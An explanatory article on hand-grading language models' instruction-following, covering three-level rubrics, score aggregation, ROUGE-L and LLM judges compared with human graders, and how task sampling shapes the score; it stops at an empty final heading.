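# Manual grading of instruction-following in language models: sampling, task coverage and the correct, partially correct, wrong scale

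## What does grading instruction-following by hand involve?

Manual grading measures how well a language model follows instructions. People read a sample of the model's responses and mark each one correct, partially correct or wrong, and researchers turn the marks into a score. This is slow and costs money, so researchers mostly use it when they don't trust the automatic scores or want to check them.

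### Terms and an example

A prompt is the instruction a person gives the model, along with any text the instruction applies to, such as an article to summarise. People grade the response, which is the text the model returns for that one prompt. Instruction-following means doing what the prompt asks, in both content and form. For example, a factually correct summary still falls short if the prompt asked for one sentence and the model wrote three paragraphs.

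A task category is a group of prompts that ask for the same kind of work, such as classification, summarising or free writing. Graders are the people who mark the responses, and the graders in one study form its panel. They follow a rubric, the written rules on what earns each grade. Often they also compare each response with a reference answer prepared in advance.

Suppose the prompt is "Name three Swedish cities that begin with S, in alphabetical order". The response "Skövde, Stockholm, Sundsvall" is correct. "Stockholm, Sundsvall, Skövde" is partially correct, since the cities are right but the order is not. "Göteborg, Malmö" is wrong because it names only two cities and neither begins with S. Even for this short prompt, the correct order can be ambiguous. Swedish sorts ö after z, so a response that puts Södertälje before Sundsvall follows English alphabetical order but not Swedish. The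 rubric needs a rule for such cases, preferably before grading starts.

Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann (2024), in *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?*, used a similar scale from 1 to 3, with the middle grade for answers that are partly right but inaccurate or incomplete in places. Their graders marked correctness separately from "relatedness", which covered whether the response kept to the required format. One model from 2023, a version of Llama 2 that the researchers had trained and tested in English, scored 73 out of 100 for relatedness but 47 for correctness. A study that gives a single grade for instruction-following combines the two, so whoever writes the rubric has to decide how to combine them.

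Another option is to break the prompt into yes/no questions. *INFOBENCH* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) does this because graders find it hard to agree on responses that meet an instruction only in part. The city prompt yields four questions: are there three names, are they Swedish cities, do they begin with S, and are they in order? The misordered list gets three out of four, which seems fair. But "Göteborg, Malmö" gets two out of four even though it is no use to the person who asked, so a checklist measures something somewhat different from an overall grade.

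### The steps of a study

Researchers first choose the task categories, because these determine what the final score averages. Doostmohammadi and colleagues had a limited budget for graders, so they used 20 of the 119 English-language tasks in Natural Instructions v2, a public collection of language tasks with written instructions. They wanted a range of difficulty, both long and short answers, and several types of task with some overlap as a control. They then drew 15 prompts at random from each task, for a total of 300. This is stratified sampling, which means dividing the pool into groups and drawing a set number from each.

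Every model under comparison then responds to the same prompts. The researchers remove the models' names and shuffle the responses before any grader sees them. In *Self-Instruct* (2022), an early project on training models with machine-written instructions, the graders worked in a spreadsheet that listed the responses in random order without identifying the models. This precaution mattered more than usual because both graders had co-written the paper and had written the prompts themselves.

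Graders mark the responses independently. The two in *Self-Instruct* first agreed on how to apply their four-level scale, then each rated every response to the 252 prompts alone. The initial discussion gives graders a shared standard. If they also conferred while grading, they would hide how often they disagree, which is some of the best evidence a reader has on whether the rubric works.

Researchers who collect several grades for each response need a rule for combining them. Doostmohammadi and colleagues had three graders and used the grade that at least two of them gave, which was possible in 93.5% of cases for correctness. When all three differed, they used the middle grade, so the response was recorded as partially correct even though only one grader had judged it that way. They preferred this method to averaging because a single outlying grade affects the result less. For example, grades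 of 3, 3 and 1 become 3 rather than 2.33.

The last step is to calculate the score. A correct response counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A partially correct response counts as 0 in the strict score, 1 in the lenient score and 0.5 in the half-credit score. If graders mark 60 of 100 responses correct, 20 partially correct and 20 wrong, the strict score is 0.60, the lenient score 0.80 and the half-credit score 0.70. The standard error of the strict score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 0.049, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.50 to 0.70. With 300 responses and the same strict score, the interval would narrow to about 0.055 on either side. The interval accounts only for sampling error, and only if the prompts were drawn at random from a single pool. It doesn't include grading errors.

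### Other ways to score a response

The alternative that takes the least work is to compare the response with the reference answer. Exact match gives credit only when the two are identical. ROUGE-L, introduced in 2004 to evaluate summaries, also credits partial matches. It finds the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed, and compares its length with the lengths of the texts. If the reference answer is "Skövde, Stockholm, Sundsvall", the misordered list shares two of three words in order and scores 0.67. But "Sala, Solna, Södertälje" is equally correct and scores 0, the same as "Göteborg, Malmö". This problem mostly disappears on tasks with one short correct answer, but most real requests are not like that, as Lou, Zhang and Yin (2024) point out in their survey, *Large Language Model Instruction Following*.

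Some requirements a program can check outright. "Use fewer than 100 words" takes only a word count. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built a test called IFEval from 25 types of such requirement, among them length limits, required keywords and a ban on commas, spread over 541 prompts. Small things still trip the checks. If an email has to end with a set phrase and the model puts the phrase in bold, the formatting marks break the match. So Zhou and colleagues also compute a loose score, which passes a response if any of eight versions of it passes: the original, and seven with formatting marks, the first line or the last line taken out. (Their "strict" score means that nobody tidied the response first. It has nothing to do with the strict score above.)

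Programs of this kind do not check meaning. For the city prompt, a program can check that there are three names in order, each beginning with S, but it would pass "Sahara, Scotland, Spain", none of which is a city. Compliance also depends on how the requirement is phrased. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked nine models for answers of an exact length. The models complied 54.9% of the time with "Answer using exactly N words" and 33.8% of the time with "Avoid using any number of words other than N". The word counter was accurate in both cases. Manual grading does not remove this dependence on wording if a study phrases each demand in only one way.

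An LLM judge is a language model that researchers prompt to grade a model's responses. It can grade a response alone or with a reference answer, or choose between two responses. Doostmohammadi and colleagues gave GPT-4 much the same instructions as their human graders and had it write out its reasoning before the grade. A judge is fast and, unlike a word counter, can take account of meaning, but it has trouble with the middle grade. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) found that judges were much worse at recognising a partly met requirement than a met one. Researchers often combine methods. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) used programs to check formatting and vocabulary and an LLM judge to assess meaning, and had two experts grade 250 responses to test the judge.

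The remaining alternative is to have people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The best-known case is Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor writes a prompt, gets responses from two unnamed models and votes. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had collected more than 240,000 votes when they described the site in *Chatbot Arena*, and they used the votes to rank the models.

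### Absolute grades and choices between two

A choice between two responses shows which is better, but not whether either is good. A model can win 90% of its comparisons and still fail most of its prompts, if the models it is compared with fail more of them. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) notes that a choice also doesn't show how much better one response is. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of models in many languages, graders could pick the first response, the second, or a tie, but the tie option covered both "equally good" and "equally bad", so the data didn't distinguish two perfect responses from two useless ones.

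Absolute grades show on what share of prompts, and in which task categories, a model did what the prompt asked, without comparing it to another model. They also scale better than pairwise comparisons. Ten models and 100 prompts produce 1,000 responses to grade, but comparing every pair of models on every prompt takes 4,500 comparisons, although a site like Arena avoids this by sampling pairs.

*Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), a paper on judging dialogue systems, argues that choosing between two responses is easier than giving each an absolute score, because scoring requires the grader to apply the same standard from the first item to the last. A choice can also separate two responses that would both earn "correct". Ties are common on a short scale. In the English part of the Linköping work, about 56% of the comparisons between human ratings were ties.

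The worry about keeping a steady standard is well founded. Arena voters choose between two models' answers, but they can also vote "both are bad", which is in effect an absolute grade. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Across the 14 pairs with plenty of votes in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it rose in every pair. The stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. The same voters became harsher over time, so new voters can't fully explain the rise.

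A panel that works from written rules for two weeks will presumably drift much less than Arena voters, who have no rubric. Even so, strict scores from 2024 and 2026 are not safely comparable unless the later panel regrades some of the earlier responses.

It is less clear how far a rubric can replace a side-by-side view. *MENLO* (2025), which covers 47 languages, argues that a detailed rubric makes it possible in principle to grade each response alone. Yet the LLM judges in that study did better when they saw two responses together and graded each. But *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that LLM judges that had to pick a winner were more easily swayed by assertive, wordy or flattering responses than judges that scored one response at a time. Both results concern LLM judges, and human graders may behave differently.

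When people do the grading, the two methods can give different answers, so a win rate is a poor substitute for a graded score. Bansal and colleagues had people rate single responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, choose between pairs of the same responses. The ratings and the choice disagreed in 58% of 500 comparisons. Some of that comes from ties, since a pair with equal ratings and a stated preference counts as a disagreement, and the disputed pairs tended to be close in quality. But the graders also seemed to use different criteria, favouring denser responses when they rated and accuracy when they chose.

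### How the practice arose

The first systems that followed instructions hardly needed graders. Lou and colleagues recount that these systems turned a command such as "Move any top card to an empty free cell" into a logical formula that a computer could execute. Human assessment developed around systems that write text, such as dialogue and question-answering systems. By 2021, graders' instructions could be quite elaborate. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), paid crowd workers judged first whether they could interpret a system's answer and then whether it represented its source well. The instructions warned them that fluent answers may contain slight errors that are easy to miss.

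Instruction-tuned models, which developers train to follow many kinds of instructions, changed the material that graders assess from 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, took most of its prompts from people who were already using early versions of the model. Contractors had written the prompts for the first version, when there were no users yet. Exact match and ROUGE-L require a right answer written in advance, which is impossible for many of the things users ask for.

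Program checks avoid that problem, but they soon became outdated. By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters, tiny by the standards of the time, scored above 80% on IFEval. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) introduced 58 new types of requirement that were just as easy for a program to check, and leading models of that year such as GPT-4.1 scored below 50%. They concluded that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 types.

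## When can automatic scores not replace human grades?

When a program can't check a response by counting or matching what the prompt asks for, researchers can still avoid manual grading by measuring overlap with a reference answer or using an LLM judge. Both methods work well on some kinds of task and badly on others, and an average over many tasks hides the difference. The 2024 study by Doostmohammadi and colleagues at Linköping University shows this in detail. Its models and judge are long out of date, but most of the reasons word overlap failed still apply.

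### The Linköping study

The researchers wanted responses of uneven quality, since responses that are all correct can't be used to test whether an automatic score detects mistakes. They started from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, whose training text was only 0.15% Swedish, and the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-SW3, whose training text was 26% Swedish. They trained three versions of each to follow instructions, one on English data, one on Swedish data and one on an equal mix. They tested the English versions in English, the Swedish versions in Swedish and the mixed versions in both, which made 12 configurations, six per language. Each responded to the same 300 prompts, so there were 3,600 responses to grade. GPT-3.5 had translated the prompts and training data into Swedish, so the Swedish half of the study doesn't show how models handle prompts that Swedish speakers write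 themselves.

The three graders were bilingual and had the reference answers. The researchers took the graders' majority grade for correctness as the standard and compared four automatic scores with it. Two were ROUGE-L and BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of the words in two texts. The researchers tried BERTScore only in English. The other two were grades from GPT-4, one given with the reference answer in the prompt and one without.

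GPT-4 closely matched the human graders' average scores. On a scale from 0 to 100, its correctness score for a configuration differed from theirs by only 1.3 points on average. But a judge can get the average right while misgrading many individual responses, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The researchers therefore also checked whether each automatic score ranked responses in the same order as the graders did.

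### Why ties spoil ordinary correlations

The usual measure of agreement between automatic scores and human grades is a rank correlation such as Kendall's τ. It takes every pair of responses and counts how often the scores and grades rank them in the same order, giving a result from -1 to 1. But τ does not count shared ties as agreement, and ties are common on a three-point scale (55.7% of the English pairs in this study).

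*Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) describes the same problem with automatic scores for machine translation, and its small example also applies to three-way grades. Suppose graders mark four responses wrong, one partially correct and one correct. Score A gives the four wrong responses the same lowest value but ranks the partially correct response above the correct one. Score B gives all six responses different values, in an order consistent with the grades. Of the 15 pairs, Score A gets one wrong, while Score B gets six wrong because it ranks the four wrong responses against each other when the graders marked them the same. The most common version of τ is still almost the same for both scores, at 0.78 for A and 0.77 for B. Another version, used by a yearly machine translation competition for much of the 2010s, gives Score B the maximum value of 1.

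Deutsch and colleagues proposed pairwise accuracy instead, which is the share of all pairs that the automatic score gets right:

pairwise accuracy = (C + T) / N

C is the number of pairs that the score and the graders put in the same order, T is the number of pairs tied in both the score and the grades, and N is the total number of pairs. Score A gets 14/15, or 0.93, and Score B gets 9/15, or 0.60.

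Pairwise accuracy alone would be unfair to scores like BERTScore, which rarely give two responses exactly the same value. Tie calibration corrects for this by treating two responses as tied if their scores differ by less than a threshold. A program tries every possible threshold and keeps the one with the highest pairwise accuracy. If Score B's values are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, treating neighbours as ties raises its accuracy from 9/15 to 10/15, and no other threshold gives a higher result. In the Linköping study, the threshold for ROUGE-L in English was 0.061. Doostmohammadi and colleagues used one threshold per automatic score across all tasks. If each task had its own threshold, a task on which every human grade was the same would get a threshold high enough to make every response tie.

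In one of the 20 tasks, the models had to rewrite a question so that its answer changed, and every response got the lowest grade. A correlation with these grades is undefined because they don't vary, but pairwise accuracy can still be computed.

A useless score can get a pairwise accuracy well above 0. In one of the translation data sets, a dummy score that tied every pair got 0.534, and the best real score got only 0.605. The same dummy score would get about 0.56 on the Linköping English data. Pairwise accuracy also ignores how high the grades are. If the graders marked every response to a task wrong and a judge marked every one correct, the judge would still get a perfect result, because every pair would be tied in both sets of marks.

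### Short answers, long answers and the reference

The table shows the pairwise accuracy of each automatic score against the majority grade.

| Automatic score | English, short answers | English, long answers | English, all | Swedish, short answers | Swedish, long answers | Swedish, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with reference answer | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
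| BERTScore | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.66 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4 without reference answer | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

On short English answers, ROUGE-L did nearly as well as GPT-4 given the reference answer, and it costs almost nothing to run. On long answers, all four scores did much worse, and the best was only 0.10 above the worst. The averages in the table imply that 13 tasks had short answers and seven had long ones, so at 15 prompts per task, the results for long answers are based on 105 prompts per language.

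Without the reference answer, GPT-4's pairwise accuracy in English fell from 0.81 to 0.62, not far above the 0.56 for calling every pair a tie. GPT-4 also became too lenient with wrong responses. It gave the lowest grade to 65% of the responses that human graders had marked wrong, down from 88% with the reference. Its agreement with the graders on fully correct responses hardly changed (81% with the reference, 84% without).

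When an automatic judge misses failures, the error doesn't cancel out in comparisons between models, because weaker models benefit more from it. Suppose a weak model fails 80 of 100 prompts and a strong one fails 20. A judge that recognises 65% of failures, and makes no other mistakes, would count 52 failures for the weak model and 13 for the strong one. The real gap is 60 points, but the measured gap is 39.

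A reference answer helped less when a task had many possible good responses. On tasks such as writing a title for a text, GPT-4 tended to mark responses down for differing from the reference. On some other tasks it was too lenient. One prompt asked for a paraphrase of a question about bringing a mountain bike to a national park, with as many changes as possible. A model that only replaced "bring" with "take" often got full marks from GPT-4. The result was a fine paraphrase, but it ignored the instruction to change as much as possible. Such grading mistakes are especially worrying when the goal is to measure instruction-following.

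### Where word overlap goes wrong

ROUGE-L can fail on short answers too. In one task the model had to say how two sentences, A and B, relate, and the permitted answers were "B entails A", "B contradicts A" and "B neutral A". If the reference is "B entails A" and the model answers "B contradicts A", two of the three words match in order, so the wrong answer scores about 0.67. A model that picked a wrong label every time would average about 0.67 on this task, and a good model could easily average less than that on a free-writing task. Average ROUGE-L over tasks like these is therefore a poor measure of how often a model was right.

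Automatic scores can also rank one response above another when graders would mark both wrong. For example, a response that ignores the permitted labels might score 0 and a wrong label 0.67.

Exact match can reject most of the answers that people accept. In *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023), graders assessed 1,200 answers from four models of that time, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and accepted 961. Exact match rejected 78% of those 961, so it would have put the models' accuracy at about 18%, compared with 80% under human grading. It passed only one of the 239 answers that the graders rejected.

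Exact match most often missed correct answers because the models had said more than the reference did. For example, the reference answer to where the band One Direction are from was "London, England", so "One Direction are from London, England" was not an exact match. The second most common cause was open questions, such as what the Watergate scandal was. A simple fix is to measure the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the response and ignore any other words. On average this gave 0.85 to answers that people accepted and 0.23 to those they rejected, close to GPT-4's 0.89 and 0.13. But a response that lists several cities, London among them, also gets full marks.

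### Swedish and German

In Swedish, ROUGE-L dropped from 0.90 to 0.82 on short answers. The models sometimes replaced the required label with a synonym, such as *sannolikt* ("probable") for *troligt* ("likely"), and ROUGE-L gives no credit for synonyms because it measures word overlap. A strict human grader might not give full credit either, because the prompt asked for a particular word.

Doostmohammadi and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4 without a reference answer was less reliable in Swedish than in English, but their table only partly supports this. Its pairwise accuracy was lower in Swedish on short answers (0.65, against 0.69 in English), higher on long ones (0.57 against 0.50), and almost the same overall. With the reference answer, GPT-4 did as well in Swedish as in English. The researchers reasonably expected judges to do worse in languages with less training data, but the Swedish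 results are weak evidence for this.

In *Investigating Multilingual Instruction-Tuning*, Weber, Thellmann and colleagues (2024) had people and GPT-4 compare pairs of responses to German prompts. They could pick either response, call a tie, or mark both as bad. GPT-4 agreed with people on 39% of the first-turn comparisons, and people agreed with each other on 56%. Because people disagreed so often, no judge could have agreed with them on more than 59%. GPT-4's verdicts also depended on which response came first. When the researchers swapped the order, its verdict was inconsistent in 30% of comparisons on science and technology prompts, but in only 6% on mathematics. The human sample was small (66 comparisons for the first turn), so the figures for single categories mean little, but the overall gap is hard to dismiss. German is one of the best-resourced languages, so GPT-4 may be a less reliable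 judge in languages with fewer resources.

### What newer judges can do

Automatic judges have improved a lot since then. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) asked models for step-by-step instructions and had judges check each response for a critical failure, meaning one that would stop the reader from reaching the goal. One model explained how to sell a share in a jointly owned flat but left out the 30 days that the co-owners must have to respond. Three people graded 200 such responses. GPT-5, which had a reference procedure in its prompt, agreed with their majority on 83.0%, while the individual graders' agreement with the rest of the panel ranged from 84.7% to 88.5%. With 200 responses, the margin of error on GPT-5's figure is about 5 points, so the study can't clearly separate GPT-5 from a single human grader.

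The results are even better in *SLR-Eval* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can find and fix flaws in proposals for large software projects. Three judges, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, each checked every criterion three times, giving nine verdicts per criterion. Two people independently made 852 of the same checks and agreed on 89.6% of them. On average, a single verdict from a judge agreed with a single person 89.9% of the time. On the 763 checks where the two people agreed, the majority of the nine verdicts matched them 95.8% of the time. For this kind of check, a second human grader would have added little to what the judges provided.

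The judge in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, GPT-4o-mini, did less well. This small, older model decided whether pieces such as marketing emails met requirements of style and content. Its agreement with the two human experts was 0.82 and 0.83, while the experts' agreement with each other was 0.94. The lack of a reference answer may explain the gap, but the weaker judge may explain it just as well. The same judge passed at least 99% of responses from each of the seven models on the requirement to avoid contradictions. The models may have been that consistent, but a lenient judge would produce the same numbers, and an agreement figure that combines all the requirements can't distinguish the two explanations.

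Open conversation remains difficult to score automatically. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026), professional writers composed dialogues, models supplied alternative next turns, and five people rated how closely each turn matched the writer's own. The correlation with human ratings of content was 0.32 for ROUGE-L and between 0.23 and 0.40 for the LLM judges, depending on the prompt. A simpler measure, which compares lists of numbers representing each text's meaning, reached 0.58. Matching a writer's next turn differs somewhat from following an instruction, so these figures may not carry over directly.

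The same study found that judges did best when people agreed. When all five raters gave the same answer, a judge giving yes/no verdicts matched them 93% of the time. When only two of the five gave the most common answer, it matched that answer about 76% of the time. For judges that rated on a scale from 1 to 5, the figures were 63% and 34%. Some of the difference between the two kinds of judge is unavoidable, since a longer scale has more ways to disagree.

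*How2Everything*, *SLR-Eval* and *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* compared automatic judges with humans only on yes-or-no judgments. They did not test whether a judge can tell a partially correct response from a correct one, which is where *MCJudgeBench* found judges weakest. Their agreement figures therefore can't justify replacing human grades in a study that relies on the partially correct grade.

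### Less-resourced languages

LLM judges are especially tempting for less-resourced languages, which have little text and few labelled data sets to train models on, because human graders are hard to find. These are also the languages with the least evidence that LLM judges work. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveyed the ACL Anthology, the main archive of papers on language technology, up to November 2025. Of the 650 papers that mention LLM judges, 33 used one to evaluate text in a multilingual or less-resourced setting. Less-resourced languages made up at least half of the languages covered in only eight of those 33, and six of the eight were mostly about South Asia. Indigenous American and Pacific Island languages didn't appear.

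Of the 33 papers, 23 compared the judge with people or with known correct labels in at least one language, but often this was the language where checking was least needed. One paper built a judge for dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English. Three papers used judges on less-resourced languages without any check. One of them used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text and justified the choice by citing earlier work on how many languages the model covers.

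Where researchers did check, the results were poor. The survey reports that Fu and Liu (2025) measured how well judges agreed with themselves across 25 languages and found an average kappa of about 0.3. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The two people in SLR-Eval reached 0.75. Consistency was worst in less-resourced languages, and neither larger models nor multilingual training directly improved it. These results don't show how often the judges were right, but a judge whose verdict changes with the language must be wrong in at least one of them.

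Two older findings in the survey suggest what errors to expect. An early 2024 study of GPT-4 in nine languages found that it tended to give high scores when people disagreed, especially in less-resourced languages and those not written in the Latin alphabet. In *PARIKSHA*, automatic judges agreed less with people when grading single responses than when choosing between two, particularly in Bengali and Odia. This is a problem here because the method needs absolute grades for single responses. Newer judges may well do better in Odia, but their grades would have to be compared with those of Odia speakers to find out.

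### Where people still have to grade

Hand grading is unnecessary when each prompt has one short correct answer and the researcher has it. A judge model given that answer is good enough, and ROUGE-L often is too, as long as the wrong answers don't share most of their words with the right one.

People still have to grade when a prompt has many good answers and nobody has written down what a good one must contain. The automatic judges in SLR-Eval did well partly because people had prepared such criteria in advance. Researchers reviewed each of the 1,709 draft criteria twice and changed or removed 412. The judges then applied the criteria, which saved people that work.

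People also have to grade when nobody has compared the judge model's scores with those of native speakers of the language being tested, even if the judge did well in English. In a language that few models handle well, the judge may even be the same model that wrote the responses, and according to the survey, judges tend to overrate their own text.

Whether automatic scores can replace human grades also depends on the purpose of the study. Chang and colleagues had four judges score the same responses and got the same ranking of models from each, but the scores differed. Such scores are enough for a researcher who only wants to know which model is best, but not for one who wants to report that a model follows 70% of instructions, because that figure depends on the judge.

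Researchers need to check even an automatic judge that looks reliable against human grades in each task category, which takes more grading than checking its overall agreement rate. With 200 responses in total, an agreement rate of 83% has a margin of error of about 5 points. With 15 responses per category, the margin for each category is about 19 points, which is too wide to tell a good judge from a poor one. These checks can also become outdated. Deutsch and colleagues set a tie threshold for one automatic score on translations from 2021 and applied it to translations from 2022. It worked for English to German but not for Chinese to English, probably because the share of tied human scores there had risen from 23% to 41%. New models can similarly change the mix of good and bad responses, and researchers then need new human grades.

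## Which kinds of task must the sample cover?

A sample needs prompts from every kind of task that researchers want the score to describe. The proportions also matter, because the score is an average over categories and a model can be strong in one and weak in another. Suppose model A gets 90% of classification prompts right and 50% of free-writing prompts, while model B gets 70% of both. If 65% of the sample is classification, which was the share of short-answer tasks in the Linköping study, A scores 76% and B scores 70%. If free writing makes up 75% of the sample instead, A scores 60% and falls behind B, which still scores 70%.

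InstructGPT's results also depended on the kind of task. On users' prompts, people preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the model OpenAI had built it from, 85% of the time. But the training at first made the model worse than GPT-3 on several public data sets, including ones for reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, and the researchers had to adjust it to reduce the losses. They also trained one version of GPT-3 on FLAN and another on T0, both public collections of language tasks. On users' prompts, people preferred InstructGPT to each of these nearly 80% of the time. The researchers attributed this partly to public data sets favouring tasks a program can score easily, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up only about 18% of users' prompts, while free writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

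### Following what users ask

One way to choose the mix of tasks is to copy it from real use. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, contractors sorted users' prompts into ten categories. The last column shows roughly how many prompts from each category a sample of 300 would need to match that mix.

| Category | Share of users' prompts | Prompts out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
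| Generation (free writing) | 45.6% | 137 |
| Open question answering | 12.4% | 37 |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | 34 |
| Chat | 8.4% | 25 |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | 20 |
| Summarising | 4.2% | 13 |
| Classification | 3.5% | 10 or 11 |
| Other | 3.5% | 10 or 11 |
| Closed question answering (from a supplied text) | 2.6% | 8 |
| Extraction | 1.9% | 6 |

A score from this sample estimates how often the model handles a typical request well, which a company wants to know before it offers the model to similar users. But nearly half of the score comes from one category, and six extraction prompts are too few to show much about how well the model does extraction.

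Who the users are also matters. These were customers trying out early models on a test page for developers, and more than 96% of their prompts were in English. OpenAI left out prompts sent by customers' finished products. Speakers of a less-resourced language may want quite different things from a model, and researchers working on such a language will probably have no comparable record of what people ask.

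User shares go out of date too. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that practical guidance, information-seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations in 2025. Writing's share has since fallen, and practical advice now leads with 28.1%, according to OpenAI data reported in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026). A model that gets 60% of writing prompts right and 85% of everything else would score 76.5% with writing at its 2024 share of 34%, and almost 80% with writing at its 2026 share of 21%. A careless reader would mistake this change in the sample for an improvement in the model.

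New kinds of request also appear. According to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*, requests involving images and other media rose to 7.8% of messages after the company released a new image generator in April 2026. Of the ten InstructGPT categories, only "other" fits these requests.

Which category is most common depends on how researchers sort the requests. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* sorts 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from a panel of US volunteers into 28 subjects. Health is the most common, at about one conversation in ten. A request for help with a letter to a doctor could count as health there and as writing in OpenAI's data. For a study of instruction-following, I expect the kind of work to matter more than the subject, since a model can make much the same mistakes when summarising a medical leaflet or a court ruling.

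### Working from a taxonomy

A taxonomy is a list or tree of categories that researchers draw up in advance and then try to fill. In *DINGO*, Gu, Sun and colleagues built theirs by sorting, by hand, the requests in 7,265 conversations that people had shared on a public website. The tree has 130 categories on four levels, with six at the top, such as code, creation, and mathematics and reasoning, and 25, 65 and 34 on the levels below. Because developers had already trained many models on the shared conversations, the researchers had GPT-4 write new prompts in the same styles and ended up with 5,026.

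Such a tree is useful mainly because it exposes weaknesses inside a broad category. Gu and colleagues found that a model trained to follow instructions could do well in a broad category and still do worse in some of its subcategories than it did before that training. GPT-4 graded the responses, so some of these differences may be grading errors, but the general point is easy to believe because a category like "writing" covers tasks as different as birthday poems and grant applications.

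A detailed tree needs many prompts, however. A panel that can grade 300 responses from a model would have fewer than five for each of the 65 third-level categories. A small study can realistically report only top-level results and use the lower levels to vary the prompts within each category.

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, instead used a flat list of nine domains, including historical analysis, technical documentation and consumer research. They spread their 101 prompts for AI research assistants fairly evenly, with about 11 in each domain.

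Even coverage counts a rare task as much as a common one, so the average describes how broad a model's abilities are. User weighting counts each task by its share of real use, so a model can fail every extraction prompt and lose less than two points. Neither is more correct, but a reader needs to know which one a score uses. If researchers can afford only one sample, I think even coverage is usually the better choice, because they can still calculate a user-weighted average afterwards by weighting each category's score by its share of use. A user-weighted sample with six extraction prompts has too few to produce a useful score for extraction.

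The choice can also change how a whole field looks. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects, such as product animations and floor plans. They took their categories from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and argued that earlier tests concentrate too heavily on software, research and writing. Their picture of the freelance market counts each Upwork category once, but they acknowledge in an appendix that the market leans more towards software when measured by number of jobs.

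### Choosing by judgement

Researchers can also pick tasks by hand to get the spread they need, as Doostmohammadi and colleagues did with their 20 Natural Instructions tasks. This suited them because they wanted to find out where automatic scores fail, so they needed both short and long answers more than they needed typical requests.

The average over such a selection is harder to interpret. Of the 20 tasks, four are about whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, and three are about who a pronoun refers to. Together these make up 35% of the score, though probably few people ask a chatbot for either. Every response to the question-rewriting task got the lowest grade, and that task counts for 5% of the score. Without it, the model that scored 47 for correctness would have scored just over 49. The overlap between tasks was deliberate, but the score of 47 applies only to these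 20 tasks and can't be generalized to a wider population of requests.

Researchers who choose tasks by judgement should write down the reasons for each choice before running any models. Otherwise a reader can't rule out that they kept only the tasks that gave interesting results.

### What exclusions do to the claim

Every study leaves out some kinds of task, often for good practical reasons. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of the 64 categories of work listed on Upwork. Mazeika and colleagues excluded desktop software because graders viewed all the work in a web browser, which couldn't run it. They excluded search engine optimisation (getting a website to appear higher in search results) because graders would have had to wait to see whether it had worked. They also excluded work that requires a team or contact with a client.

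These exclusions make grading possible, but they limit the result to work that one person can finish alone and a grader can judge immediately. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a perfect score might still do worse than people at the excluded kinds of work.

Leaving out content writing and related categories affects the score more directly. The 2025 study excluded them because AI could already do many of those projects. That makes sense for a test meant to track future progress, but it makes the result too low as an estimate of how much freelance work AI can do. The best agent in the study completed 2.5% of the projects (newer agents do far better). If writing had made up a tenth of the projects and the agent had completed 80% of those, its score would have been about 10%.

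About 20 other categories were eligible, but no project from them reached the final set. The paper gives the number of eligible categories as 43 in one place and 45 in another, while its list of exclusions leaves 46. The discrepancy is small, and readers can spot it only because the researchers printed the full list, as more studies should.

A category's prompts can also cover less than its name suggests. "Language Tutoring & Interpretation" is one of the 23 categories, but the rules exclude tutoring because it involves talking to a client, so the projects in it are presumably not live lessons.

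The name of a whole test can have the same problem. Scale AI's *Instruction Following*, a leaderboard retired in January 2025, used 1,054 prompts written by people. The categories it lists are all kinds of free writing or brainstorming, with no classification, extraction or summarising. Reviewers also screened out prompts that a simple internet search could answer. OpenAI's o1 came first with a score of about 92, which is good evidence that it could write to detailed instructions but doesn't show whether it could pull the dates out of a contract.

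### Prompts that are hard to label

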